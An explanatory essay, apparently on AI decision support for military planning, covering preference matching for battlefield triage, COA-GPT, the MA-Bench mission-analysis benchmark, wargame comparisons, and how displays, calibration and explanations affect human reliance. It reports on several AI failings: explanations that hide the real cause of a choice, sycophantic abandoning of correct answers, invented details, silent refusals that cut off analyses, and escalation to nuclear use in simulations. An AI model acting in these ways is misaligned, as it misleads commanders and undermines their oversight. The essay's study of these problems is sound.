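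Pooling commanders' choices can completely hide their disagreement. If one commander prefers B nine times out of ten and another prefers A nine times out of ten, their pooled choices split evenly and the fitted gap is zero, just as it would be if neither had a preference. Madison and colleagues note that most methods learn from one person or treat several people as one. They list conflicting feedback as an open problem, along with how to preserve critical information that only a minority holds. On a planning staff, that minority might be the only legal adviser.

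They also hope that such systems will keep a headquarters' expertise when its people move to other posts. A new staff could benefit a great deal from what their predecessors learned about road speeds and loading times. Keeping preferences is less welcome, because the new commander may not know that the software still ranks plans by her predecessor's taste for risk.

In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) describe building a simplified war game in which software could learn from the way people played. One difficulty they point out with learning from demonstrations is that in war it is often unclear which action deserves the credit for a result. They suggest that a range of nearly optimal plans may be more useful than a single "optimal" one, which seems right when the scores are guesses about what someone wants.

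### In the Moment: matching a particular medic

In the Moment, a DARPA research programme, tries to make a machine decide as a particular trusted person would. It starts from the fact that experts disagree. DARPA (2025) says the programme studies difficult decisions without a clear right answer, mainly in battlefield triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first. When the programme began, DARPA (2022) wanted a numerical score for how closely the machine matches the person, which would predict whether the person trusts the machine.

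The researchers first have to measure how a person makes decisions. DARPA (2023) gave this work to two companies, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology. The Soar Technology team used psychological questionnaires and short triage problems, described in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025). In one problem, the participant sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Participants score high on an attribute for saving the most lives if they consistently favour the casualty with better odds, and low if they go to the most critical patient first. Another attribute is the weight a person gives to patients' likely quality of life after treatment.

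Cohn and colleagues turn each person's answers into a probability distribution, because a medic who leans towards saving the most lives won't choose that option every time. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 problems per scenario. Participants didn't have time for that many, so the researchers used fewer and smoothed the results.

They then compare the person's distribution with the machine's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and measures how far each is from that average. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic favours the more survivable casualty in 8 problems out of 10. The divergence is 0.07 if the machine does so in 5 problems and 0.28 if it does so in 2. If the machine also does so in 8, the divergence is 0,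 but they might be a different 8, so the medic and the machine could still disagree on as many as 4 of the 10 problems.

The simplest way to build a matching machine is to describe the attribute in its instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) includes such instructions for military triage. The instruction for a low focus on protocol is that the model could break a rule if it believes following the rule would lead to a worse outcome.

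Kitware, another contractor, later split the work into two steps. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a program then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. If a medic's target is 0.8 and the two options are rated 0.3 and 0.7, the program picks the second. The rating is a prediction and the target represents the medic's judgement, so a reviewer can check them separately. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) explains that the program can also reuse the same ratings for a different medic. Kitware (2025) reports that the aligned system scored on average 31% better on alignment than an unaligned one.

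### Do people trust a machine that matches them?

In an early trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute. They thought about 12 problems per attribute had been too few, and that participants hadn't understood the cases clearly enough. After they added injury scores to the cases and changed the method, alignment predicted trust for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both attributes only after they rescored the same data with a new scoring method. That scoring method may well be better, but they developed it after seeing the disappointing result, so it needs a test on new participants.

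*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the machine's triage decision matched the participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Trust was lower when the machine gave no explanation, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.10). Explanations had the largest effect on people who already agreed with the machine, which suggests that they did little to persuade anyone else.

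The latest results come from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured each participant on four attributes:

- how far they favour patients who weren't to blame for the incident
- how far they favour members of their own unit
- how much they protect themselves from danger
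- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have

Participants then rated decisions from aligned, unaligned and deliberately misaligned systems. They tended to trust more closely aligned systems more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the ratings. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an unaligned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.7 in the formula above. The two results are compatible because a small but consistent preference shows up much more clearly in a forced choice than in a rating.

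DARPA's target for the current phase was also 85%, up from 60%. Kitware first described this as the share of choices that favour an aligned system over an unaligned one, and McVay and colleagues appear to have met the target by that definition. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes it as the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. Getting people to delegate 85% of their decisions would be a much bigger achievement, and a choice between two machines can't demonstrate it because it doesn't give a medic the option of deciding for herself.

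Cohn and colleagues didn't tell participants whether a person or a machine had made the decisions. This keeps prejudice about machines out of the ratings, but it doesn't show what medics would do if they knew. British medics took part in a similar trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025 and learned about the AI only afterwards, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl's account doesn't include results.

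A more basic problem is that people may trust a machine because it shares their faults. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treated first. A medic who favours her own unit's wounded over a more badly wounded prisoner breaks that rule. A machine that copies her choices breaks it too, but gets a high alignment score. An army using this method would need to decide which attributes a user may set and which are already fixed by law.

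The programme has since moved into cybersecurity, where the machine has to balance keeping data secret against keeping systems running. All the results above concern triage and involve choosing between a few prepared options, whereas planning an operation also requires people or machines to come up with the options.

### What a commander types into COA-GPT

Language models can do this from ordinary prose. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early example from the US Army Research Laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model's instructions included excerpts from military doctrine on forms of attack and defence. In the test, the software received a mission statement with orders to move friendly forces across a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the north-east. It also received the coordinates of four bridges, a list of every unit's type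 and position and, in some runs, a map image.

The software could return several plans within seconds, each with a name, a short description of the strategy and a sketch. The user picked one and asked for changes in plain language. In the experiment, these requests followed a script so that every plan got the same ones. The first request was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to assign one bridge to the scouts and send most of the other units towards the enemy artillery in two groups.

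The finished plan gave each unit one command, either to attack a particular enemy or to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way. Goecks and Waytowich ran these plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 hostile ones. They report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than an expert human or programs trained by trial and error.

The test shows that a model can turn prose into orders that a simulator can execute, and revise them on request. It is weaker evidence that the model understood what the commander wanted, because the scripted requests were already orders for particular units and left little to interpret. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, and friendly units kept following their first command unless they got a new plan.

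The scoring didn't closely match the mission either. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or each retreat across a bridge. It gained nothing for seizing the objective, which the commander had asked for. Suppose one plan gets all 16 units across, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 4, but never reaches the objective. It scores 160 + 120 − 40 = 240. Another plan gets all 16 across, destroys 8, loses 6 and takes the objective. It scores only 180. Goecks and Waytowich also counted casualties on each side separately, which helps, but those counts don't show whether a plan took the objective.

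### Planning systems since 2024

Newer systems divide the work among several models and test plans before anyone sees them. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents find routes, analyse the situation, write the plan and check it. The system then tests the plan against a simulated opponent. Its mission success was 19.4% higher than that of a model that wrote a plan in one step, and its average operational cost was 41.7% lower. These gains come from simulation, so they depend on how realistically the simulated enemy behaves.

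The US military is already trying such tools. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a planning system from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe began piloting in 2025. Its uses include wargaming and generating courses of action for a whole theatre.

Researchers have also started to grade plans on more than whether they win in simulation. For *WARBENCH* (2026), three experts in military law broke legal principles into checklists, and a language model used these to grade the courses of action that other models produced. This can catch an unlawful plan that would have won the battle, but a plan that passes may still not serve the commander's purpose.

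The most informative test so far is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., October 2026). It tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on ten invented crises. For each crisis, the models received ten to twelve documents of the kind a planning staff gets at the start, among them the order from higher headquarters, intelligence reports, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The models then had to write a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words, stating the problem before anyone proposed a solution.

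Military planners had written 1,257 requirements for a good analysis, and another model checked whether each was met. An analysis earns 9 points for including a critical item, 5 for an important one and 2 for a useful detail. It loses 5 or 9 points for specific errors, such as treating an uncertain report as fact. If the desirable items in a scenario are worth 500 points in total, and a model earns 300 but makes two errors of each size, its score is (300 − 28) / 500, or 0.54.

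The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, pass rates were 58% for points that a single document stated outright, 49% for points that required combining several facts, and 33% for judgements that the model had to infer. Results also varied by part of the analysis:

| Part of the analysis | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must and must not do | 72% |
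| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander will need for her decisions | 31% |

In one scenario, the president has ordered the military to protect civilians in Cuba and to prepare plans for regime change, which need separate approval. The models had to infer that these orders are in tension, because any sign of preparation for regime change would support the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. A model can repeat both orders accurately and still merge them into one operation.

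Omissions accounted for about 60% of the failures on desirable points, and outright wrong statements for less than 2%. An officer reading such an analysis would find few false sentences. Each analysis also made three to five of the errors the planners had listed in advance, about two of them critical.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't have human staffs write analyses under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether a brigade staff would do better than 62%. Expert judgement of the results is also uncertain. When four planners graded a sample, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Most of the team work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military, but they have released the documents and grades so others can check them.

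### Do models choose as experts would?

Wargames offer a more direct comparison, because people and models can face the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams to play through a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. They then had language models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation simulate such teams. The models' responses broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly on individual actions and could be more aggressive. They also varied with the model and with whether it simulated a discussion before deciding.

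They also found that telling a model the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices, a result that matters more for specification. This seems to conflict with In the Moment, where a model's choices do follow the attributes it is given. The difference may come from the tasks. In triage, each option expresses more or less of the attribute, and Kitware's program explicitly selects for it, whereas in the wargame a character description was one detail in a long scenario. A commander's remark that she is cautious about escalation could have as little effect if it is one detail in a long briefing.

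Those models are now old. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer ones play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The result is alarming, but it doesn't measure how far the models depart from human choices, because experts didn't play the same games. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites recent crisis simulations as evidence that models can generate strategic responses and assess escalation, but a model could do both and still rank outcomes differently from the people it advises.

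No published wargame seems to compare the latest models with expert teams working from the same written intent. Such a study would need several human teams, because experts also differ from each other. If two expert teams chose the same action in 60% of moves, a model that matched a typical team in 58% would be about as close to it as another expert team. If the expert teams agreed in 90% of moves, 58% would be a poor result.

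### Checking a plan that sounds right

Suppose a commander types, "Open the road to the town by Friday so that the hospital can be resupplied." The software returns a clear, well-organised plan that opens the road on Thursday, but it uses every fuel truck for the assault and leaves none for the supply convoy. The plan meets the deadline without allowing the hospital to be resupplied, and its fluent prose makes the commander less likely to look for the fault.

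People make such mistakes too. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, gave company commanders situations that their battalion's orders didn't cover, and compared their responses with what their battalion commanders wanted. He reported in 2000 that the responses matched in only about a third of cases. An army should therefore measure how often its officers misread intent before it rejects machines for doing so.

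The Army's usual safeguard is the back-brief, and a commander can easily ask software for one. In the example, the software might correctly reply that the purpose is to resupply the hospital and the deadline is Friday, even though the plan has no trucks for the convoy. MA-Bench suggests that such omissions will be common, since the models did about twice as well at setting out the higher mission and intent as at identifying what the commander would need to know later. In a more demanding back-brief, the commander would ask what could make the operation fail even if the road opened on time, or which trucks would carry the medicine.

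People can also ask the software why it chose a plan, but its answer may not reveal the real cause. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models practice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models became more likely to pick the first option on new questions but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

The evidence is better for having the machine question the person. In a 2023 study, Belinda Li and colleagues had language models interview people about their preferences before making decisions for them. People's answers often predicted their choices better than their own written instructions did. The interviews took no more effort than writing instructions and raised considerations people hadn't thought of. The tasks included article recommendations and everyday moral questions, so the finding may not apply to war. But a question such as "Would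 it be enough to fly the supplies in?" takes little effort to answer, and the software could learn from the answer whether the commander cares about the road itself.

Rehearsing hard cases lets the staff test what the machine does instead of relying on its description of itself. The commander decides a set of difficult cases without seeing the software's choices, and the staff compares the commander's choices with the software's. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a tool that could help by showing the choices of a model with a given attribute setting beside those of a model without it. McVay and colleagues found that medics' answers to prepared problems predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in virtual reality, which is some evidence that short cases predict behaviour in more realistic ones, at least for people. Nobody seems to have shown the same for a planning model.

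Rehearsal takes many cases. If the software makes no unacceptable choice in 50 of them, the staff can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 6% on similar cases. A headquarters that asked for 100 plans a day could still get several bad ones. A new version of the model would need a new rehearsal, because the same words may not produce the same choices.

Even a few realistic cases can expose failures that a back-brief would miss. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off every Claude Fable 5.1 analysis of one crisis in mid-sentence, and four out of five analyses of another, with no message that the model was refusing. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on the other eight crises, so a staff that had rehearsed only those would have discovered the problem during the operation.

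## Can people act well on what the machine shows them?

An officer who has rehearsed with a planning model and knows roughly how often it fails still has to judge the particular plan on her screen. How well she does this depends partly on the interface. Its designer decides whether she sees one plan or several, whether the software ranks them, how it displays uncertainty, how much reasoning it shows and how it identifies its sources. The designer can also have her commit to her own answer before she sees the machine's. Researchers have tested most of these choices in experiments, usually with students or paid online participants.

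### How to score a person who takes advice

People can misjudge a machine's advice by rejecting it when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. Researchers score these mistakes separately because overall accuracy can hide the difference. A person who always agrees with software that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without catching any of its errors.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, call rejecting good advice "disuse" and accepting bad advice "misuse". They also list a less obvious error, in which a person recognizes bad advice but replaces it with another wrong answer. This last error can't happen when there are only two plans and one is right. Most of the experiments below offer exactly two plans, so they are easier than a real staff's work in at least that respect.

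### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen and colleagues are best known for a model of what a display should contain. They took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and applied them to the machine as well as to the world around it. For the port's air defence, the levels might look like this:

- **Level 1, what it is doing:** "Track 14 classed as hostile. Proposed action: engage from launcher 2."
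- **Level 2, why:** "Left the civil corridor, no transponder signal, descending. Launcher 2 has the clearest line of fire."
- **Level 3, what it expects and how sure it is:** "Over the fuel berths in four minutes. Probability hostile 0.90. Height uncertain because of rain."

Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can anticipate what an aircraft will do without first noticing it. Chen and colleagues don't think a display has to work that way. They suggest that a person short of time might need only the proposed action and the expected result, not the reasons.

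They also insist that transparency shouldn't always increase trust. If a display shows that the software is unreliable in rain, the lieutenant should trust the software less in rain. A designer who judges displays by how much they increase users' trust in the software could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle on simulated missions. For each mission, the software offered a first and a second plan. The first plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because it didn't account for information from outside the software, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

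Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the software's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage. The third also listed uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." The percentages below come from an Australian defence review, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), and the last column combines them.

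| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices in 8 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasons and doubts | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Anyone who took the first plan every time would have got 5 out of 8. People beat that score only slightly with the barest display, and by almost two with the fullest. Adding the doubts barely changed how often they accepted good advice, but it made them much better at rejecting bad advice. Workload and response time didn't increase, although both had in earlier research.

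*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger and more recent experiment, with less encouraging results. In it, 131 Australian undergraduates each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easy each was to spot. Software advised them which to choose, and its advice was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

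Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised correct acceptances from 85% to 91%. Correct rejections barely changed, from 72% to 73%. The average time for a correct decision fell from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds, and students rated their workload slightly lower.

Combining the two rates gives correct choices in about 82% of missions with the basic display and 86% or 87% with the fuller one. In practice missions without any software, the same students chose correctly 84% of the time. The comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and the students may have improved afterwards, but it suggests the basic display may not have helped.

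The kind of error may explain why rejections improved in one experiment but not the other. Mercado's software gave accurate reasons but lacked information that the participant had, so listing the reasons made the gap easier to find. In the Australian task, the reasons themselves contained the mistake. If the software missed rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. A student had to notice that the graph left something out, and a neat graph gives little incentive to check for omissions. A planning staff will meet both kinds of error, and a display that helps them catch one may not help with the other.

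Other studies also found mixed results. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara's team, which Tatasciore's team cites, more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Selkowitz and colleagues, whom Bhaskara reviews, had people monitor a robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Seeing the robot's predicted outcomes helped people understand its reasoning and what would happen next, but also seeing its uncertainty didn't help them further. In a route-planning study by Wright and colleagues, participants who saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw only reasons.

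In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators were no more accurate when they could choose how much they saw than when the display was fixed. The designer therefore still has to decide what belongs on the screen.

### When 90% means 70%

A clearly displayed confidence level can still mislead people if it is wrong. Suppose air-defence software labels each of 100 aircraft as hostile with 90% confidence, but only 70 are hostile. The software is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

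The port commander's ratio is lower, with a wrongful shot four times as bad as a miss, so the crew should fire when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is above 0.80. A crew that believes the label engages all 100 aircraft. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, the crew expects 10 wrongful shots and 40 units of harm, but the actual figures are 30 and 120. Although the crew followed the commander's judgement exactly, it did more harm than if it had held fire on every aircraft, which would have caused 70 units.

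This is simple to fix if someone has kept records. Developers compare past labels with what the aircraft turned out to be, then change the display to show 70% for aircraft of this kind. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a single correction fitted to new examples removed much of this error.

Records are harder to keep in war. If only seven out of ten aircraft labelled 90% likely to be hostile prove hostile, that may just be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated program would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. A unit may never learn what it shot at, and it learns even less about aircraft it let pass. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration got worse as new data differed more from the training data, so a correction based on last month's records might not work after the enemy changes its methods,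 for example by using new decoys.

To be useful, the software must not only be well calibrated but also give hostile and harmless aircraft different probabilities. If one track in ten is hostile, a program that marks every track "10% hostile" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the lieutenant decide which one to watch.

### Does showing confidence help?

In Tatasciore's experiment, about half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time, and set up the missions to match. In each block of 100 missions, the advice was right in 45 of the 50 labelled "highly" confident and 30 of the 50 labelled "somewhat" confident.

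Even with perfect calibration, the labels brought no overall benefit, although students did use them. They rejected less of the wrong advice when it had the higher label (64%, compared with 74% for the lower one), but they also accepted more of the right advice, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

This is less surprising than it seems, because when there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, advice with a 60% chance of being right is still better than the other option. The label alone therefore never gave a student a reason to change her answer, and at best indicated when to check more carefully.

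In the port, some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the lieutenant gets 100 recommendations to fire, with the same mix of labels, and a wrongful shot again does four units of harm for every one done by a miss. If she accepts every recommendation, she fires 25 wrongful shots, for 100 units of harm. If she fires only on the higher label, she fires 5 wrongful shots (20 units) and misses 30 bombers (30 units), for a total of 50. Using the label would halve the harm, even though it didn't help the students, so this experiment alone isn't a good reason for an army to drop confidence displays.

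Seeing a program's confidence in its advice also helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft in a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter. The program was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many did the opposite of what it advised whenever its confidence was low, which usually worked but failed when the advice was right.

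### "Likely" and other words

Intelligence reports usually express probability in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for written analysis since 2015, gives each phrase a range:

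| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids analysts to state a confidence level (how good the evidence is) and a likelihood (how probable the event is) in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

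"Very likely" covers nearly the whole gap between the port commander's two thresholds, 0.80 and 0.952. A crew that hears it should fire under the lower cost ratio and hold under the higher one. If the commander's threshold is 0.90, the crew needs the number, because "very likely" includes probabilities both above and below 0.90.

Setting official meanings for phrases doesn't ensure that people learn them. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's phrases on 924 people in 2019. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up didn't help much, so briefing templates would probably work better with the range beside each phrase.

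In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested some analysts' worry that numbers look more scientific than they are. Numerical estimates made national security professionals less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. The worry had more support when participants made the estimates themselves, because numbers then increased overconfidence. Words may also be adequate for some tasks. Tatasciore's team used words for the confidence labels because numbers take more effort to interpret, and cites earlier studies in which people judged about as accurately with either.

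### One answer, several, or a ranked list

A single recommendation is quick to read, but it leaves the lieutenant nothing to compare it with. A list of five provides alternatives, though four of the five may be poor. It is better to let the length of the list depend on the evidence, as a technique called conformal prediction does. The software lists enough possibilities to include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. A clear radar echo might produce only "airliner", while a noisy one might produce "airliner, transport or bomber".

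Jesse Cresswell and colleagues reported in 2024 that people classified things more accurately with such lists than with lists of a fixed length and the same guarantee. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. An enemy who uses new decoys violates that assumption, which also makes calibrated probabilities unreliable. The method also suits identifying things better than planning, since a plan doesn't have one right answer that a list can contain.

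Ranking raises a separate problem, because people favour whatever comes first. In a 2007 study, Bing Pan and colleagues showed students Google results, sometimes in reverse order, and the students still tended to choose the top links. Experiments with unmanned vehicles often mix the effect of a plan's rank with the effect of its position. In Tatasciore's task, the recommended plan was always plan A and always appeared on the left of the graphs. A military staff might prefer such a plan partly because of its position.

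A rank also hides how small a lead is. Suppose software estimates a 62% chance of success for one plan and 60% for another, each with a standard error of ten points. If the errors are independent, the first plan has only about a 56% chance of being better, but the screen still ranks it first. Showing the two ranges side by side, or calling the plans tied, would be more accurate and would let the commander choose for reasons the software doesn't account for.

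Some designers would drop the recommendation altogether. Thao Le and colleagues (2024) gave participants evidence for and against each possible answer and let them decide. These participants were more accurate than people who got a recommendation and relied less on the software, but they also turned down slightly more of the good suggestions. Barnes and colleagues describe military planning software that partly works this way, displaying how its options differ in fuel use and time to target. An officer can see what she would give up with each option even though she can't see how the software produced it.

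### When explanations help

Explanations are meant to let an officer check the reasons for a machine's recommendation, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, they made people more likely to accept the software's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from software about as accurate as they were. People working with the software did better than either people or the software alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. The study predates today's language models.

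Later work with language models found the same problem. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help, and found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But designers can't count on contradictions to alert people to wrong answers, because a model that writes better contradicts itself less without necessarily being right more often.

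Explanations have helped when they made checking the machine's answer much easier than doing the whole task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people working on large mazes caught more of the software's errors when they were shown a line through the maze, which they could check much faster than they could find a route themselves. An officer can also quickly check a vehicle marked on a satellite image. A paragraph on why an enemy brigade will attack at dawn is harder to check, because she would have to repeat much of the analysis.

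The wording can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2025 that people learned more when an explanation contrasted the software's choice with the one they would probably have made. For the besieged town, the explanation might read, "You may prefer the river road because it is shorter, but last night's rain has closed the ford." An officer who knows that the ford has reopened can see at once the advice is out of date.

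### Making people decide first

Buçinca and colleagues had earlier tried to stop people from accepting answers without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw the software's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait for the suggestion, click to see it, or first make their own choice, which they could then change.

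These obstacles reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, but didn't eliminate the problem. They worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard, so they helped less with some of the users who most need it. Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) reported that a gentler version, in which the software shows only part of an explanation and the user has to complete it, also reduced over-reliance.

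Deciding first has a drawback, because people become attached to their own answers. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the software's were less likely to agree with it, even when it was right. Whether deciding first improves accuracy therefore depends on how good the software is. If the software does better than the officer nine times in ten, making her less likely to agree with it will usually make her decisions less accurate.

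How people can form their own view before seeing the machine's also depends on how much time they have. If a planning staff has six hours, requiring each officer to write down her preferred plan before seeing the software's takes little of that time and leaves a record of what people thought without it. A lieutenant with 20 seconds has no time for a compulsory delay, but she could still form a view first if the display showed her the track and its behaviour a few seconds before the classification. There seems to be no published test of that in air defence.

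### Where the information came from

Provenance, the record of where information came from, how old it is and who last checked it, can matter more than any explanation. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, and three reports then call it hostile. Each report is three times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is harmless. If the reports are independent, the odds that it is hostile are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%, and the crew may fire under either of the commander's cost ratios. If all three repeat one drone operator's sighting, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, and the crew should hold fire under both.

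People can't distinguish these cases from a screen that shows only "three sources." The display would need to trace each report to the original observation and merge the copies. Directive 203 requires human analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to separate information from assumptions. Software that fuses sensor data could meet the same standard only if its developers had built it from the start to keep each report linked to the original observation.

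Adding a date isn't always enough. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy using software that suggested route changes. When the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also gave the age of the report, this benefit disappeared. According to Bhaskara, the age seemed to create ambiguity. An officer told that fog was reported an hour ago still has to judge whether it has cleared.

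A designer could show what a report's age implies next to the age itself, as in "Fog reported one hour ago; fog here usually clears within 40 minutes." For a building, a useful line might be "Last confirmed as a barracks three years ago; no check since." An officer who reads that knows to ask for a new image before anyone approves a strike.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can condense 40 overnight reports into one page, but the summary can lose most of the features discussed so far. Suppose a report reads, "A driver who crossed on Tuesday thought the bridge might not take heavy vehicles," and the summary reads, "The bridge cannot take heavy vehicles." The summary leaves out who made the observation, when they crossed and that they were unsure, so it looks like an engineer's finding.

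Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found this pattern in 2025, when they compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Most of the ten models they tested drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, and asking for accuracy made this worse. Those models are now old, and intelligence reports differ from journal articles. But the models in this year's MA-Bench still leave things out. Omissions caused far more of their failures than false statements did, and a reader can't catch an omission by reading the summary closely.

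Smooth prose also makes it hard to see how doubts add up. If a paragraph makes five independent claims, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three. A staff could ask the model to attach a probability to each claim, using the phrases and ranges from Directive 203, and then check those probabilities against events as it would for radar tracks.

Models also invent details, such as a unit number or a time that appears in no report. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that common tests encourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If the test deducts nine points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.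 The port commander's threshold for firing can be calculated the same way.

A model's tendency to agree with its user is harder to see in its output. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants often adjusted their answers to fit an opinion the user had mentioned, and gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. A commander who types "Summarise the evidence that the enemy is withdrawing" may get an accurate account of only the evidence for a withdrawal. It is safer to ask "What is the enemy doing, and what evidence points the other way?" Staff officers could also keep the commander's view out of the prompt, just as a good analyst might prefer not to know what the general hopes to hear.

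Links to sources are the most promising remedy. In Kim's experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. But a link helps only if the source supports the claim. Nelson Liu and colleagues checked four AI search engines in 2023 and found that about a quarter of the citations didn't fully support the sentences they were attached to. In 2025, journalists examined about 3,000 AI assistant answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them.

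Software can do some of this checking before an officer sees the page, such as by flagging any number or place name that doesn't appear in the linked report. Links that open at the exact sentence, instead of at the top of a 30-page document, would also help. Links don't show which reports the summary left out, so the staff also needs a list of the reports the model received but didn't use.

### Better decisions and better ratings

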